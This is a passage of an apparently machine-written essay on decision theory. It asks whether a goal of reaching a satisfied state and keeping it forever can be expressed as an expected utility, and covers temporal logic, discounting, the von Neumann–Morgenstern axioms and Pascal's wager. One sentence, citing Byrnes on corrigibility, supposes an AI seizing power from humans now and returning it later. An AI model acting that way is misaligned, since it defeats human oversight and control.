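# Can the goal of reaching a satisfied state and staying in it forever be written as a utility to maximise?

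## The question and the concepts it needs

A persistence goal is the goal of bringing about some condition and then keeping it forever. Examples are lasting contentment and a heating controller's task of bringing a greenhouse to 20 °C and holding it there. Decision theory, the study of how to choose between actions, usually represents goals by giving every outcome a number, its utility, and treating the agent as seeking the highest utility it can expect. *Aspiration-based designs 1. Informal introduction*, an essay which questions whether anyone can build advanced AI safely this way, calls it the conventional view, on which agents should maximise some function of the state or history of the world.

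The two descriptions fit together easily when more is better. A trader who wants money can use the amount of money as the utility, so a richer outcome always has a higher utility. A persistence goal has no such quantity. At 20 °C the greenhouse is as warm as it should be, and more heat would make things worse. What, then, does an agent maximise if it wants to reach one condition and stay in it?

### Agents, histories and utilities

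An agent is anything that observes its surroundings and chooses actions based on what it observes. A person, a chess program and the greenhouse controller are all agents. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, describes the model that economics and game theory use. At each step the world is in some state, which the agent may observe only partly and with noise. The agent updates its beliefs by Bayes's rule and picks an action, and the world moves to a new state that depends on the old state, the action and chance. A terminal goal is one the agent pursues for its own sake. The controller's terminal goal is to hold the temperature at 20 °C, and keeping the fuel tank full is only a means to that goal.

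A state describes the world at one moment. The greenhouse example needs only three states, "cold", "right" and "hot", and "right" is the satisfied state, meaning the goal is met at that moment. A history is the whole sequence of states and actions, finite or endless, such as cold, heat, right, wait, right, wait, and so on. A policy is a rule that says what the agent does after each possible history so far, such as "heat after any history that ends in cold, otherwise wait". A Markov decision process (MDP) combines a set of states and a set of actions with fixed probabilities of moving from one state to another after each action. For example, heating a cold greenhouse might make it right with probability 0.8 and leave it cold with probability 0.2, whatever happened earlier.

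A utility function gives each outcome a number, so that the agent prefers the gamble with the higher expected number. When the outcomes are histories, the expected utility of a policy π is

EU(π) = Σ U(h) · P(h | π),

where the sum runs over all histories h, and P(h | π) is the probability that the policy produces h. (For endless histories, which are too many to list, an integral replaces the sum.) A policy that leads to a history worth 10 with probability 0.7 and to one worth 4 with probability 0.3 has an expected utility of 8.2, so the agent prefers it to a certain 8. The numbers have no meaning beyond such choices. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, point out that a value of "4.3" tells us nothing by itself. If one doubles every utility and adds five, the agent still makes the same choices.

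A reward is a number that the agent receives at each step. The utility of a history is built from its rewards, most simply by adding them. If the controller gets 1 for every step at the right temperature and 0 for every other step, the history cold, right, right has a utility of 2. Much of the ambition of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that trains agents by reward, depends on using rewards to express goals. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) examines Richard Sutton's conjecture that every goal and purpose amounts to maximising the expected sum of some reward signal. If Sutton is right, such a signal must exist for a persistence goal.

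### Why one moment is too little

*Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) distinguishes transient goals, which an agent drops once it reaches them, from invariant goals, which it must maintain at all times. A self-driving car's destination is a transient goal, and its safety constraints are invariant goals. A persistence goal requires the agent to reach a state, as with a destination, and then maintain it, as with a safety constraint. The time at which the agent must switch from reaching the state to maintaining it is not fixed in advance.

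Suppose utility depends only on the state at a single moment, as in *A simple toy coherence theorem*, a post on an AI research forum in which only the state at a final time T has value. Write S for a step at which the state is satisfied and N for one at which it is not. The histories SSSS and NNNS end alike, so they get the same utility, although the greenhouse was right throughout the first and only at the last step of the second. Choosing another moment leaves the same problem. If only the second step counts, for example, SSSS ties with NSNN. Whether satisfaction lasts depends on more than one moment, so a utility function of a single moment cannot represent it.

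Many planning programs of the 1990s had this limitation. Haddawy and Hanks (1998), in *Utility Models for Goal-Directed, Decision-Theoretic Planners*, searched the proceedings of three planning conferences and found 67 papers that reported a planning algorithm and made clear what counted as success. In 55 of them, success depended only on what was true when the plan ended. That standard cannot express deadlines, prevention, or maintenance, such as keeping a condition true from noon to midnight.

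Steven Byrnes gives a more recent case in *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, an essay on AI systems that people can switch off. A ranking of far-future states can express "there will be lots of paperclips" but not "the humans will remain in control". The closest condition it can express is "the humans will ultimately wind up in control", which an AI could meet by taking power from people now and returning it much later.

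Defining utility over histories removes the obstacle. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995) defines utility as a function from whole state histories to real numbers. It treats this function as the designer's measure of performance, which the agent need not represent. Such a function can assign 1 to SSSS and 0 to NNNS.

Adding history to the state, for instance a counter of the steps since the last lapse, lets a utility over states take the past into account, but not an endless future. Even when the counter stands at a million, a lapse could come at the next step, unless the world makes lapses impossible.

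### Target states and success metrics

The word "goal" can mean a target state, which an agent's actions aim at, or a success metric, a quantity by which the agent judges how well things are going. For a student, the diploma is a target and the average mark is a metric. A persistence goal is a target, but maximisation requires a metric. Asking whether the goal has a utility function therefore means asking whether maximising some metric amounts to having that target.

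Abel and Ho similarly distinguish a goal's form from its meaning. They treat rewards as a notation for preferences between policies. Two reward functions that look different can express the same preference, and a reward that looks right can express an unwelcome one. They imagine a runner who wants to finish the Boston marathon in under four hours and, to stay motivated, tries to beat the previous day's time. If slipping back isn't penalised, the best behaviour under that metric is to improve, get slower and improve again, without end. A controller rewarded for each *arrival* at 20 °C would have the same incentive to let the greenhouse cool.

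### The cheap answer

For any goal that a history either meets or fails to meet, let the utility of a history be 1 if it meets the goal and 0 if it does not. The expected value of this indicator utility is 1 × P(goal) + 0 × (1 − P(goal)), which is the probability of meeting the goal. A persistence goal always has such a probability, so in this sense it can be written as a utility to maximise.

The construction is old and still in use. Haddawy and Hanks showed that, for goals judged at the end of a plan, two-valued utility functions are the only ones for which a higher chance of success always means a higher expected utility. *General agents contain world models* (Richens and colleagues, 2025) defines an optimal agent for a set of goals as a policy that maximises the probability of achieving each goal.

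The indicator measures only success. *Preferential Semantics for Goals* (Wellman and Doyle, 1991) illustrates this with a hungry monkey whose goal is to have bananas. A two-valued utility gives every successful outcome the same value, however long the monkey waited, however poor the bananas are, and whether or not it slipped on a peel. Similarly, a greenhouse that is right from the first step and one that becomes right only after a million steps both score 1. A defender can reply that the stated goal is only to reach the satisfied state and stay there, and that an agent that minds the delay has a second goal. That seems correct, though someone who hopes for lasting contentment may well care how many years pass before it begins.

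### Why the cheap answer settles little

A more serious problem is that the same trick works for behaviour that nobody would describe as pursuing a goal. Suppose a faulty controller opens the windows whenever the greenhouse is cold. If we assign utility 1 to every history in which each action is the one this controller would take at that point, and 0 to all others, the controller scores the maximum of 1 with certainty. The same trick works for any policy. *Measuring coherence of policies in toy environments* states that, similarly, every policy is optimal for some reward function over states and actions.

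Byrnes shows that a familiar test of irrationality is less conclusive when utilities range over histories. A restaurant customer pays a cent to swap a pineapple pizza for a mushroom one, then another cent to swap back, and keeps doing this. The customer is wasting money if they care only about which pizza ends up on the table, but is buying cheap entertainment if they enjoy making the waiter run to the kitchen. The swaps alone don't show which preference the customer has.

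Rewards become equally easy to find if they may depend on everything that has happened. Bowling and colleagues note that one can simply pay, at each step, the change in the utility of the history so far:

r(t; h) = u(h followed by t) − u(h),

where t is the latest step and h is what came before it. Added along a finite history, the intermediate terms cancel and the total is the utility of the whole, less its starting value. The price is a complete memory of the past, which a limited agent may not have. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, use an existence argument of the same family: if the set of histories with acceptable behaviour is not empty, then some reward function has optimal policies that produce such behaviour. Their argument establishes that there is something to look for, and the rest of their proposal, which is to learn the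 reward from users' feedback, concerns how to find it.

The triviality objection is strongest against anyone who infers that a system has a goal from the fact that its behaviour maximises some utility. Here we start with the goal, which determines which histories score 1, and the faulty controller does badly by that standard. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) guards against triviality in a similar way, by measuring how far a policy is directed at a utility function chosen beforehand, such as +1 for obtaining a piece of cheese and −1 otherwise. *Measuring coherence of policies in toy environments* considers a different remedy, which is to admit only simple reward functions. Even with these remedies, the mere existence of a utility function shows little, because nearly everything has one, so a formalisation of a persistence goal has to be justified in some other way.

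### Four tests

First, the utility should rank outcomes as the goal does. Bowling and colleagues set a strict standard, requiring the reward to rank one policy at least as high as another exactly when the goal does. Abel and Ho describe a looser one, which divides policies into good and bad and requires only that every good policy have a higher value than every bad one. Among histories that are certain to happen, a persistence goal ranks those that meet it above those that do not. It is less clear what the goal implies about gambles.

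A best policy should also exist. With some utilities over endless histories, policies can get ever closer to a limit that none of them reaches, so no agent can maximise the utility. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends AIXI, a theoretical model of an ideal learning agent, from rewards to any *continuous* utility function. Roughly, a utility function is continuous if two histories that agree for long enough have nearly the same utility. The indicator utility of a persistence goal is not continuous, because two histories can agree for a million steps before one stays satisfied for good and the other does not.

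The third requirement is that the best policies reach the satisfied state and stay there, wherever the world allows it. The marathon runner's metric fails this requirement because its best policy keeps leaving the condition the runner wanted. A metric can also fail by giving the same score to a policy that stays and one that does not. Wellman and Doyle complain that all-or-nothing goals give a planner no basis for choosing among plans that all succeed, and no guidance when no plan can succeed.

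Finally, the ranking should stay the same over time. Someone might decide in the morning to go to bed early, then prefer to stay up when evening comes, despite having learned nothing new. An agent whose ranking changes like this may plan to stay in a satisfied state forever but abandon the plan partway through, and so fail at a goal that requires the state to last.

### Two repairs

We can compare the proposals on one small decision problem. The greenhouse boiler has broken, and at step 0 the agent must choose between two repairs. Its later actions don't affect the outcome.

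The repair "quick" takes effect at once. With probability 0.90 the state is satisfied from step 0 onward. With probability 0.10 the repair ruins the boiler, and the state is never satisfied.

The "careful" repair takes ten steps, numbered 0 to 9, during which the state is not satisfied. With probability 0.99, the state is satisfied at every step from step 10 onwards. With probability 0.01, this repair too fails permanently.

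Between them the two repairs can produce only three patterns of satisfaction: satisfied from the start, satisfied after ten steps, and never satisfied.

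## Stating exactly what "forever" demands

Someone who wants to be satisfied forever may want to be satisfied at every moment from now on, to become satisfied one day and remain so, or just never to lose satisfaction for good. Temporal logic, which computer scientists use to specify how a system should behave over time, distinguishes these wishes. Let p mean "the state is satisfied". Then □p ("always p") holds if the state is satisfied at every step from now on, and ◇p ("eventually p") holds if it is satisfied now or at some later step.

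The order of the combined symbols matters. The formula ◇□p, "eventually always", expresses the persistence goal. It holds if, for some n, the state is satisfied at every step from n onwards. The formula □◇p holds if the state is satisfied infinitely often, which means that for every n, it is satisfied at some step from n onwards.

### Five readings

The table lists five readings from strongest to weakest, so a history that meets one also meets all those below it. As before, S and N stand for satisfied and unsatisfied steps, and step numbering starts at 0.

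| Reading | Formula | A history that meets it but not the reading above | A goal of this form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | □p | SSSS… | Never let a reactor overheat |
| Eventually always | ◇□p | NSSS… | Give up smoking for good |
| Almost all of the time | G¹p | N at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, …, otherwise S | Keep a website running, with ever rarer maintenance |
| Infinitely often | □◇p | SNSNSN… | Keep going back to see one's family |
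| Eventually once | ◇p | SNNN… | Climb Mount Everest |

Ordinary temporal logic cannot express how often something happens, so Forejt and Krčál (2015), in *On Frequency LTL in Probabilistic Systems*, added an operator for it. G¹p holds if

lim inf (satisfied steps among the first n) / n = 1 as n → ∞.

In other words, the share of satisfied steps eventually stays above any given percentage below 100. The history in the table has 10 lapses in its first 1,024 steps and only 20 in its first 1,048,576, but the lapses never stop. Forejt and Krčál give the example of a network service that must shut down for maintenance again and again but still answer queries with frequency 1. Its controller can meet both requirements only by shutting it down less and less often.

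"Infinitely often" is much weaker. If the state is satisfied only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, it is satisfied infinitely often, but the share of satisfied steps falls to zero. *A Probabilistic Temporal Logic with Frequency Operators and Its Model Checking* (2011) points out this possibility.

◇□p seems the right reading of lasting contentment. A person who is unhappy today has already failed to satisfy □p, and □◇p permits ever longer bad spells. G¹p comes closer, because bad days become ever rarer, and that may be all one can reasonably want. But the bad days need never stop, and the wish was for a state that does not end.

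A goal can also combine two readings. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) describes a typical requirement, that an agent should eventually stay within a set of goal states and never enter a trap. In symbols this is ◇□goal ∧ □¬trap, where ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". A greenhouse controller, for example, might have to reach 20 °C and hold it without ever bursting the boiler.

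### Safety, liveness and the hierarchy

In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) distinguished safety properties from liveness properties. A safety property rules out some bad thing, and any history that violates it does so irreparably at some identifiable step. A liveness property is one that every finite beginning can still go on to meet. □p is a safety property because nothing can undo the first lapse, while ◇□p is a liveness property because any beginning followed by SSS… satisfies it. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. The requirement from Hahn and colleagues is that the agent avoid the trap (safety) and reach the goal states and stay there (liveness).

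Liveness is a broad category, which includes every reading in the table except the first. Manna and Pnueli (1990), in *A Hierarchy of Temporal Properties*, made finer distinctions. They start from a set of "good" finite beginnings and ask how many beginnings of an endless history must be good:

- all of them, for a safety property;
- at least one, for a guarantee property;
- infinitely many, for a recurrence property;
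- all but finitely many, for a persistence property.

If a beginning counts as good when it ends in a satisfied step, these four conditions are □p, ◇p, □◇p and ◇□p, where p means that the current step is satisfied. Recurrence and persistence are duals, since a history fails to become satisfied and stay that way exactly when it is unsatisfied infinitely often.

Every safety or guarantee property is also both a recurrence property and a persistence property, but the reverse doesn't hold. The hierarchy ranks kinds of requirement by how complex they are, so □p counts as a persistence property even though it is harder to achieve than ◇□p. Its persistence form is "from some step on, there has been no lapse so far". G¹p doesn't fit any of the four classes. It requires infinitely many persistence properties to hold together, one for each percentage that the share of satisfied steps must eventually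 stay above, and such a combination need not itself be a persistence property.

Software engineers rarely write down persistence requirements. Of the 55 standard patterns classified in the documentation of Spot, a software library for temporal logic, 37 are safety properties, 12 are recurrence properties and only one is a persistence property. A likely reason is that, as Manna and Pnueli note, a persistence formula allows any delay before the system settles down, which is of little use to a customer.

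### Maintenance goals in planning

AI planning researchers call the goal of keeping a condition true a maintenance goal. In *Maintenance Goals of Agents in a Dynamic Environment*, Baral, Eiter and colleagues argue that □p is too strict a definition, since maintaining something includes restoring it after it has gone wrong. They find □◇p too strict as well. A customer service department trying to keep its inbox empty may answer messages as fast as possible and still never empty it, because new ones keep coming. They think such a department still maintains its inbox, just as a cleaner isn't at fault if people keep sending them away because the room is in use.

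Their alternative, which develops an idea from *Maintainability* (Nakamura, Baral and Bjäreland, 2000), separates what the agent does from what the environment does. A policy *k-maintains* a condition p if, from every state that can arise under the policy and the environment's interference, it brings p about within k steps, provided that the environment does not interfere during those steps. This requires that, at every step of a history, p or some interference occurs within the next k steps.

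Baral and colleagues illustrate the definition with two buffers that hold up to three objects each. The environment drops objects into the first buffer. At each step the agent can move one object to the second buffer or process one that is already there, and its goal is to keep the first buffer empty. No policy can guarantee that the first buffer will ever be empty again, because the environment can keep refilling it. But even when both buffers are full, an undisturbed agent can empty the first in six steps by processing three objects and then moving three across, so the goal is 6-maintainable.

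This definition suits inboxes, tidy rooms and consistent databases, where disturbances never end and recovery matters most. It doesn't capture the persistence goal, because the history SNSNSN… passes with k = 1 even without any interference, since satisfaction is never more than one step away. Failure is quick to detect, though. If k + 1 unsatisfied states occur in a row with no interference among them, the policy has failed, so the requirement is a safety property in Alpern and Schneider's terms. No finite sequence of states can prove that ◇□p has failed, which causes a problem for utilities.

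### Why no continuous utility fits

Let U be the indicator utility of the persistence goal. We need a distance between histories to say exactly how U fails to be continuous. Manna and Pnueli use 2⁻ʲ, where j is the first step at which two histories differ, and 0 if they never differ. A sequence of histories then converges to a limit if its members match the limit for more and more steps from the start. A utility is continuous if, whenever histories converge to a limit, their utilities converge to the utility of that limit.

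Let aₖ be the history that is satisfied for k steps and never again, and let bₖ be the history that is unsatisfied for k steps and satisfied ever after.

- As k grows, aₖ converges to SSSS…. Every aₖ is a failure with U = 0, but the limit is a success with U = 1.
- As k grows, bₖ converges to NNNN…. Every bₖ is a success with U = 1, but the limit is a failure with U = 0.

The indicator utility therefore jumps both up and down when passing to a limit of histories. For □p it can only jump up, because a limit of histories without lapses also has no lapse, while for ◇p it can only jump down.

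These jumps occur at every history, so U is discontinuous everywhere. We can keep the first k steps of any history and continue with either S forever, which succeeds, or N forever, which fails. For large k, both continuations are as close to the original as we like. Alpern and Schneider use the same two kinds of ending in one of their proofs.

No continuous utility can rank histories as the goal does, with all successes equal and every failure below them. Suppose that V is continuous and gives every success the same value c. For any failure f, let hₖ consist of the first k steps of f followed by S forever. Each hₖ is a success, so V(hₖ) = c. Since hₖ converges to f and V is continuous, V(f) = c as well, so V ranks every failure equal to the successes.

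Letting successes differ in value, for example by preferring those that begin sooner, doesn't help. Suppose only that V is continuous and puts every success above every failure. Let s and s′ be two successes, and let fₖ consist of the first k steps of s followed by N forever. Each fₖ is a failure, so V(s′) > V(fₖ). Since fₖ converges to s, continuity gives V(s′) ≥ V(s). Exchanging s and s′ gives V(s) ≥ V(s′), so all successes have the same value and the previous argument applies.

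Both proofs assume that every sequence of satisfied and unsatisfied steps is possible, but some environments exclude many of them. If satisfaction, once reached, can never be lost, the only possible histories are the bₖ and NNNN…. A utility of 2⁻ᵏ for bₖ and 0 for NNNN… is then continuous and ranks every success above the only failure. No continuous utility can do this while valuing all the successes equally, because they converge to that failure.

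### What this means for discounted sums

The usual way to add up endless rewards is to shrink each one according to its delay:

V(h) = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …,

where rₜ is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Suppose that every reward lies between 0 and 1. Two histories that agree for their first n steps receive the same first n rewards, so their values differ by at most

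γⁿ + γⁿ⁺¹ + γⁿ⁺² + … = γⁿ/(1 − γ),

which shrinks to zero as n grows. With γ = 0.9, histories that agree for 100 steps differ in value by less than 0.0003. A discounted sum of bounded rewards is therefore continuous, and it cannot put every success above every failure. Giving the rewards a memory changes nothing, because two histories that have agreed so far also share the past on which the rewards depend. The argument does need a bound, since rewards that grew as fast as γᵗ shrinks would cancel the discounting.

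Discounted rewards can rank a failure above a success. Suppose the agent receives 1 for each satisfied step and 0 for each unsatisfied one, with γ = 0.9. A greenhouse that is right for the first ten steps and never again has a value of about 6.5. One that is wrong for the first ten steps and right forever after has a value of about 3.5, although only this second greenhouse meets the goal. Raising γ to 0.99 corrects this ranking, but the failure again has the higher value if the initial period lasts 69 steps or more in both cases. Every γ below 1 has such a threshold.

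*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) calls the persistence goal "stability". It reports as well known that there is no general translation from temporal-logic goals to discounted rewards, and shows that average rewards can express these goals if the rewards have a finite memory. In a particular environment, a discounted reward can still have best policies that reach the satisfied state and stay there, since a best policy only has to beat the other policies available in that environment.

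### What observation can settle

*Safety and Liveness of Quantitative Properties and Automata* (Boker, Henzinger and colleagues, 2023) describes an imaginary "ghost monitor" that reads an infinite history one step at a time and tracks which verdicts are still possible. For □p, the monitor can report failure at the first step where p is false, and for ◇p, it can report success at the first step where p is true. For ◇□p, it can never report either, because both remain possible after any finite number of steps.

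Boker and colleagues extend the idea to quantities. A finite stretch of history is enough to refute any false claim that a discounted sum is at least, or at most, some number, but no finite stretch can refute any such claim about a system's long-run average response time. The persistence goal resembles the average in this respect.

Discontinuity can leave an agent with no best policy, and it also makes learning harder. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023), in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, call an objective uniformly continuous if, for any tolerance, there is a number of steps H such that any two histories that match for the first H steps have values within that tolerance of each other. They prove that for every such objective, some algorithm finds a nearly best policy with high probability, from a number of samples that can be bounded in advance.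 They also cite an earlier proof that this guarantee does not hold in general for temporal logic objectives over endless histories.

A pair of boilers shows why. One never breaks, and the other has a one-in-a-billion chance of breaking for good at each step. The second is certain to break eventually, so it fails the persistence goal. Yet a learner who watches it for a million steps has a 99.9% chance of seeing no difference from the first.

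Knowledge of how the world works can let us prove that a system will reach a state and stay there forever, which we could never confirm by observation. Manna and Pnueli describe two methods of proof that we can combine for a persistence goal. To show that a system reaches a condition, we find a measure of its distance from the condition and show that this distance keeps falling. To show that the condition then lasts, we show that no possible step destroys it. Suppose each step of heating brings a cold greenhouse at least one degree closer to 20 °C without overshooting, and no step moves it away once it is there. Then the controller will bring the greenhouse to 20 °C and keep it there forever. This conclusion is only as reliable as our model of the greenhouse.

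## Valuing gambles when one of the prizes lasts forever

A persistence goal divides histories into successes and failures, but an agent can seldom choose a history directly. It chooses between gambles, such as the two boiler repairs, and must rank a 0.99 chance of success against a 0.90 chance. The standard theory of such rankings comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who proved in the 1940s that anyone whose preferences obey four axioms ranks gambles by the expected value of some utility function.

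### The four axioms

Write A ≽ B if the agent finds gamble A at least as good as gamble B, and A ~ B if it finds them equally good. Write pA + (1 − p)C for the gamble that yields A with probability p and C otherwise. In the version that Bowling and colleagues give, the axioms are:

| Axiom | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | A ≽ B or B ≽ A | The agent can compare any two gambles, if only to call them equal. |
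| Transitivity | If A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C | Preferences don't run in circles. |
| Independence | For 0 < p < 1, A ≽ B exactly when pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C | Mixing the same third gamble into both options doesn't change their ranking. |
| Continuity | If A ≽ B ≽ C, then pA + (1 − p)C ~ B for some p from 0 to 1 | Some chance of the best, with the worst as the alternative, is exactly as good as the one in between. |

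Continuity here concerns probabilities, not histories, so the indicator utility can satisfy this axiom even though it is not a continuous function of histories.

Let P(A) be the probability that gamble A meets the persistence goal, and let the agent rank gambles by P. Completeness and transitivity hold because P gives each gamble a number. The mixture pA + (1 − p)C succeeds with probability pP(A) + (1 − p)P(C), so exchanging A for B changes the total in the same direction as it changes P, and independence holds. For continuity, the required p is

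p = (P(B) − P(C)) / (P(A) − P(C)),

or any p at all if P(A) = P(C). Let A be the careful repair, B the quick one and C certain failure. Then p = 0.90/0.99 = 10/11, so the agent would be indifferent between the quick repair and a 10/11 chance of getting the careful one.

The plain goal is therefore an expected-utility goal, and the axioms allow only one way to rank its gambles. If an agent obeys the axioms, finds all successes equally good and all failures equally bad, and prefers success to failure, its utility has only two values and is the indicator utility on a different scale. Someone who cares only about certainty, and regards a 0.99 chance of success as no better than none, violates independence. They prefer certain success to certain failure, but become indifferent when a small chance of failure is mixed into both.

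*VNM agents and lotteries involving an infinite number of possible outcomes* points out that the theorem covers gambles with finitely many outcomes. A boiler that might break at any step has infinitely many possible outcomes, but this isn't a problem here because the probability of success is still well defined.

In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) warn that a goal written as a reward must obey these axioms and a fifth about time. They doubt that completeness is always appropriate, since values such as happiness and justice may not be comparable, and they note that independence excludes some attitudes to risk. In *Representation of strongly independent preorders by vector-valued functions*, McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2017) recall that von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves found completeness "very dubious". This doubt doesn't affect the plain goal,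 which has only success and failure to compare, but it does apply when someone must weigh lasting contentment against justice.

### When duration counts as well

Under the plain goal, a million satisfied steps followed by permanent failure are worth 0, the same as no satisfaction, though most people would think they were worth something. An agent with this goal alone would give up a guaranteed million satisfied steps for a 0.001 chance of staying satisfied forever, or even for a chance a billion times smaller.

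Some philosophers deny that satisfaction is better when it lasts longer. Epicurus taught that endless time contains no more pleasure than limited time, for anyone who understands the limits of pleasure. If so, there is little reason to want contentment to last. In "Well-Being and Time", David Velleman argued instead that a life's value is not the sum of the values of its moments, since a life that improves can be better than one that declines through the same moments in reverse. NNSS could then be better than SSNN, although each has two satisfied steps. A utility over histories can express either view, but a count of satisfied steps cannot. Velleman's view is easier to combine with a persistence goal, because both make a history's value depend on how it turns out.

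Suppose, though, that duration does count, and that n satisfied steps followed by permanent failure are worth n. Forever is then worth more than every finite number, so it seems natural to give it the value ∞. A 0.001 chance of forever, with nothing otherwise, has the expected utility

0.001 × ∞ + 0.999 × 0 = ∞,

which exceeds the 1,000,000 of a sure million steps. Continuity requires some chance of forever that is exactly as good as the million steps, but every chance above zero is worth ∞ and a zero chance is worth 0. No p gives 1,000,000.

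The plain goal leads to the same choice without violating continuity. Under it, the million steps are worth exactly as much as nothing, so the break-even chance is p = 0. Continuity fails when finite spans are ranked better than nothing but worse than any nonzero chance of forever.

*Taking Stock of Infinite Value* (Bartha, 2007) shows that an infinite utility violates two conditions besides continuity, both of which seem beyond dispute: a gamble is better if its prizes are better, and it is better if it gives a better chance of the better prize. Suppose one coin yields forever on heads and a million steps on tails, and another yields forever on heads and nothing on tails. Both have infinite expected utility, so the agent is indifferent between them. It is also indifferent between the two repairs, since 0.99 × ∞ = 0.90 × ∞. Using an infinite utility to account for duration therefore removes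 the preference for the more reliable repair, which was the one distinction that the plain goal got right.

### Pascal's wager

Blaise Pascal's argument for religious belief is the classic case of a prize that lasts forever. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal’s Wager* quotes Ian Hacking calling it "the first well-understood contribution to decision theory". If God exists, those who commit themselves to belief gain "an infinity of infinitely happy life", while all other combinations of belief and fact have finite value. If the probability q that God exists is above zero, belief has the expected utility q × ∞ + (1 − q) × (something finite) = ∞. The expected utility of unbelief is finite, so Pascal concludes that we should wager for God.

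Hájek (2003), in *Waging War on Pascal's Wager*, argues that Pascal's conclusion, that you should wager for God, doesn't follow even if all his premises are true. Suppose you toss a coin and wager for God only if it lands heads. Half of infinity is still infinity, so this strategy has the same expected utility as wagering outright. So does wagering only if your lottery ticket wins. Someone who ignores the question and goes for a beer still has some chance of ending up a believer, so going for a beer has infinite expected utility too. Every act then has the same expected utility, which gives you no basis for choosing between them.

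George Schlesinger had proposed breaking such ties by choosing the act with the highest probability of winning the prize. Hájek finds the rule plausible but notes that Pascal's argument doesn't contain it. For a persistence goal, following the rule is the same as maximising the expected value of the indicator utility, and an agent that uses this utility from the start never faces the tie.

### Three repairs

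*Lexicographic utility* replaces the single number with a list. The agent compares the first entries, and considers the second only if the first are equal. For lasting satisfaction, the first entry could be the probability of staying satisfied forever, and the second the expected value of everything else, including finite spans of satisfaction and an early start. The careful repair then beats the quick one because its probability is 0.99 rather than 0.90. If both had a 0.99 chance, the quick repair would win on the second entry because it takes effect ten steps sooner. The LessWrong post *VNM expected utility theory* explains that Melvin Hausner developed the general theory in 1952 by dropping the continuity axiom and keeping the others.

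The drawback is that the second entry almost never matters. The post notes that two options seldom have exactly the same effect on the most important thing, so the agent ought to keep thinking about which is slightly better for it. Someone who ranks immortality first could choose socks by colour only after finding no difference in how each pair affects the chance of immortality. The post applies the theory to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, who would take an 80% chance of living forever, plus a 0.0001% chance of a googolplex years, over an 80.0001% chance of any finite lifespan.

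Bartha's *relative utilities* keep ordinary numbers and infinity but measure each outcome against another. U(A, B; Z) is the utility of A relative to B, with Z as the zero point. In ordinary cases it is the ratio

U(A, B; Z) = (u(A) − u(Z)) / (u(B) − u(Z)).

The value of A relative to B, with Z as the baseline, is infinite if the agent would rather have any chance of A, however small, with Z otherwise, than have B for certain. If Z is never being satisfied, then two million satisfied steps are worth 2 relative to one million, and being satisfied forever is worth ∞. If values are instead measured relative to being satisfied forever, that outcome is worth 1 and every finite span is worth 0. Bartha proves that an agent can compare options by their expected utility relative to the best outcome. On this scale, the careful repair scores 0.99 and the quick one 0.90.

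These are the same numbers the indicator gives, and they have the same weakness. Jordan Howard Sobel objected to a similar proposal on the grounds that a scale on which all finite goods score 0 misrepresents how they relate to each other. Bartha replies that the agent can recover the differences by measuring finite goods against one another. This works, but the agent no longer has the single number for each outcome that we set out to find. Bartha also says that the new notation doesn't show why anyone should have Pascal's preferences. Calling a prize infinitely valuable means that one would take any chance of it over the alternatives, so its infinite value can't also be the reason for taking that chance.

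*Surreal numbers*, which John Conway invented, include infinite numbers that obey the ordinary rules of arithmetic. One of them, ω, is larger than every whole number, but ω/2 is smaller than ω and ω + 1 is larger. Chen and Rubio (2020), in *Surreal Decisions*, prove a version of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem for these numbers. If being satisfied forever from the first step is worth ω, starting ten steps late could be worth ω − 10. The careful repair is then worth 0.99ω − 9.9, which is more than the quick repair's 0.90ω. Even continuity holds in a sense, since a 1,000,000/ω chance of being satisfied forever is exactly as good as a million satisfied steps. That chance is infinitesimal, which means it is above zero but smaller than every ordinary positive number.

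An agent must therefore be able to assign infinitesimal probabilities. The theory still excludes an agent that prefers any infinitesimal chance of forever to a million steps. Chen and Rubio also consider only problems with finitely many possible states, because the mathematics of infinite surreal sums is unfinished, so the theory does not yet cover the boiler that might break at any step.

Hájek also objects that such repairs make salvation surpassable. Pascal thought nothing could be better than salvation, but ω + 1 is better than ω, and a third entry placed ahead of the other two would outrank both. This objection matters much less for a persistence goal than for Pascal's theology, because one can want contentment to last forever without believing that nothing could improve on it.

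### Putting a limit on the value of duration

We can avoid infinite value by letting n satisfied steps be worth 1 − 0.99ⁿ, so that each further step adds 1% less than the one before, and letting forever be worth 1. All the utilities are then ordinary numbers, and all four axioms hold. A sure million steps are worth almost exactly 1 and a 0.001 chance of forever is worth only 0.001, so the agent keeps the million steps. It would prefer even a single sure step, worth 0.01, to that chance.

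That is already a strange choice for an agent that wants to be satisfied forever, and there are stranger ones. A sure 459 satisfied steps are worth slightly more than 0.99, so the agent would prefer them, followed by endless failure, to a 0.99 chance of being satisfied forever. A discount factor closer to 1 makes the required span longer but doesn't remove the problem. If the value of a finite span approaches the value of forever as the span grows, then for any chance of forever below 1, the agent will prefer some sure finite span.

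The remedy is to let the value jump at forever. Suppose n steps are worth ½(1 − 0.99ⁿ) and forever is still worth 1, which is an equal mixture of the indicator utility and the previous one. Every finite span is now worth less than ½, so the agent prefers a 50% or greater chance of forever to any finite span, and weighs smaller chances against what it would give up. It also shares Yudkowsky's preference, which therefore doesn't require abandoning continuity. The axioms don't determine the size of the jump, so someone has to decide how large a chance of forever is worth a million good years.

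### Timid and reckless agents

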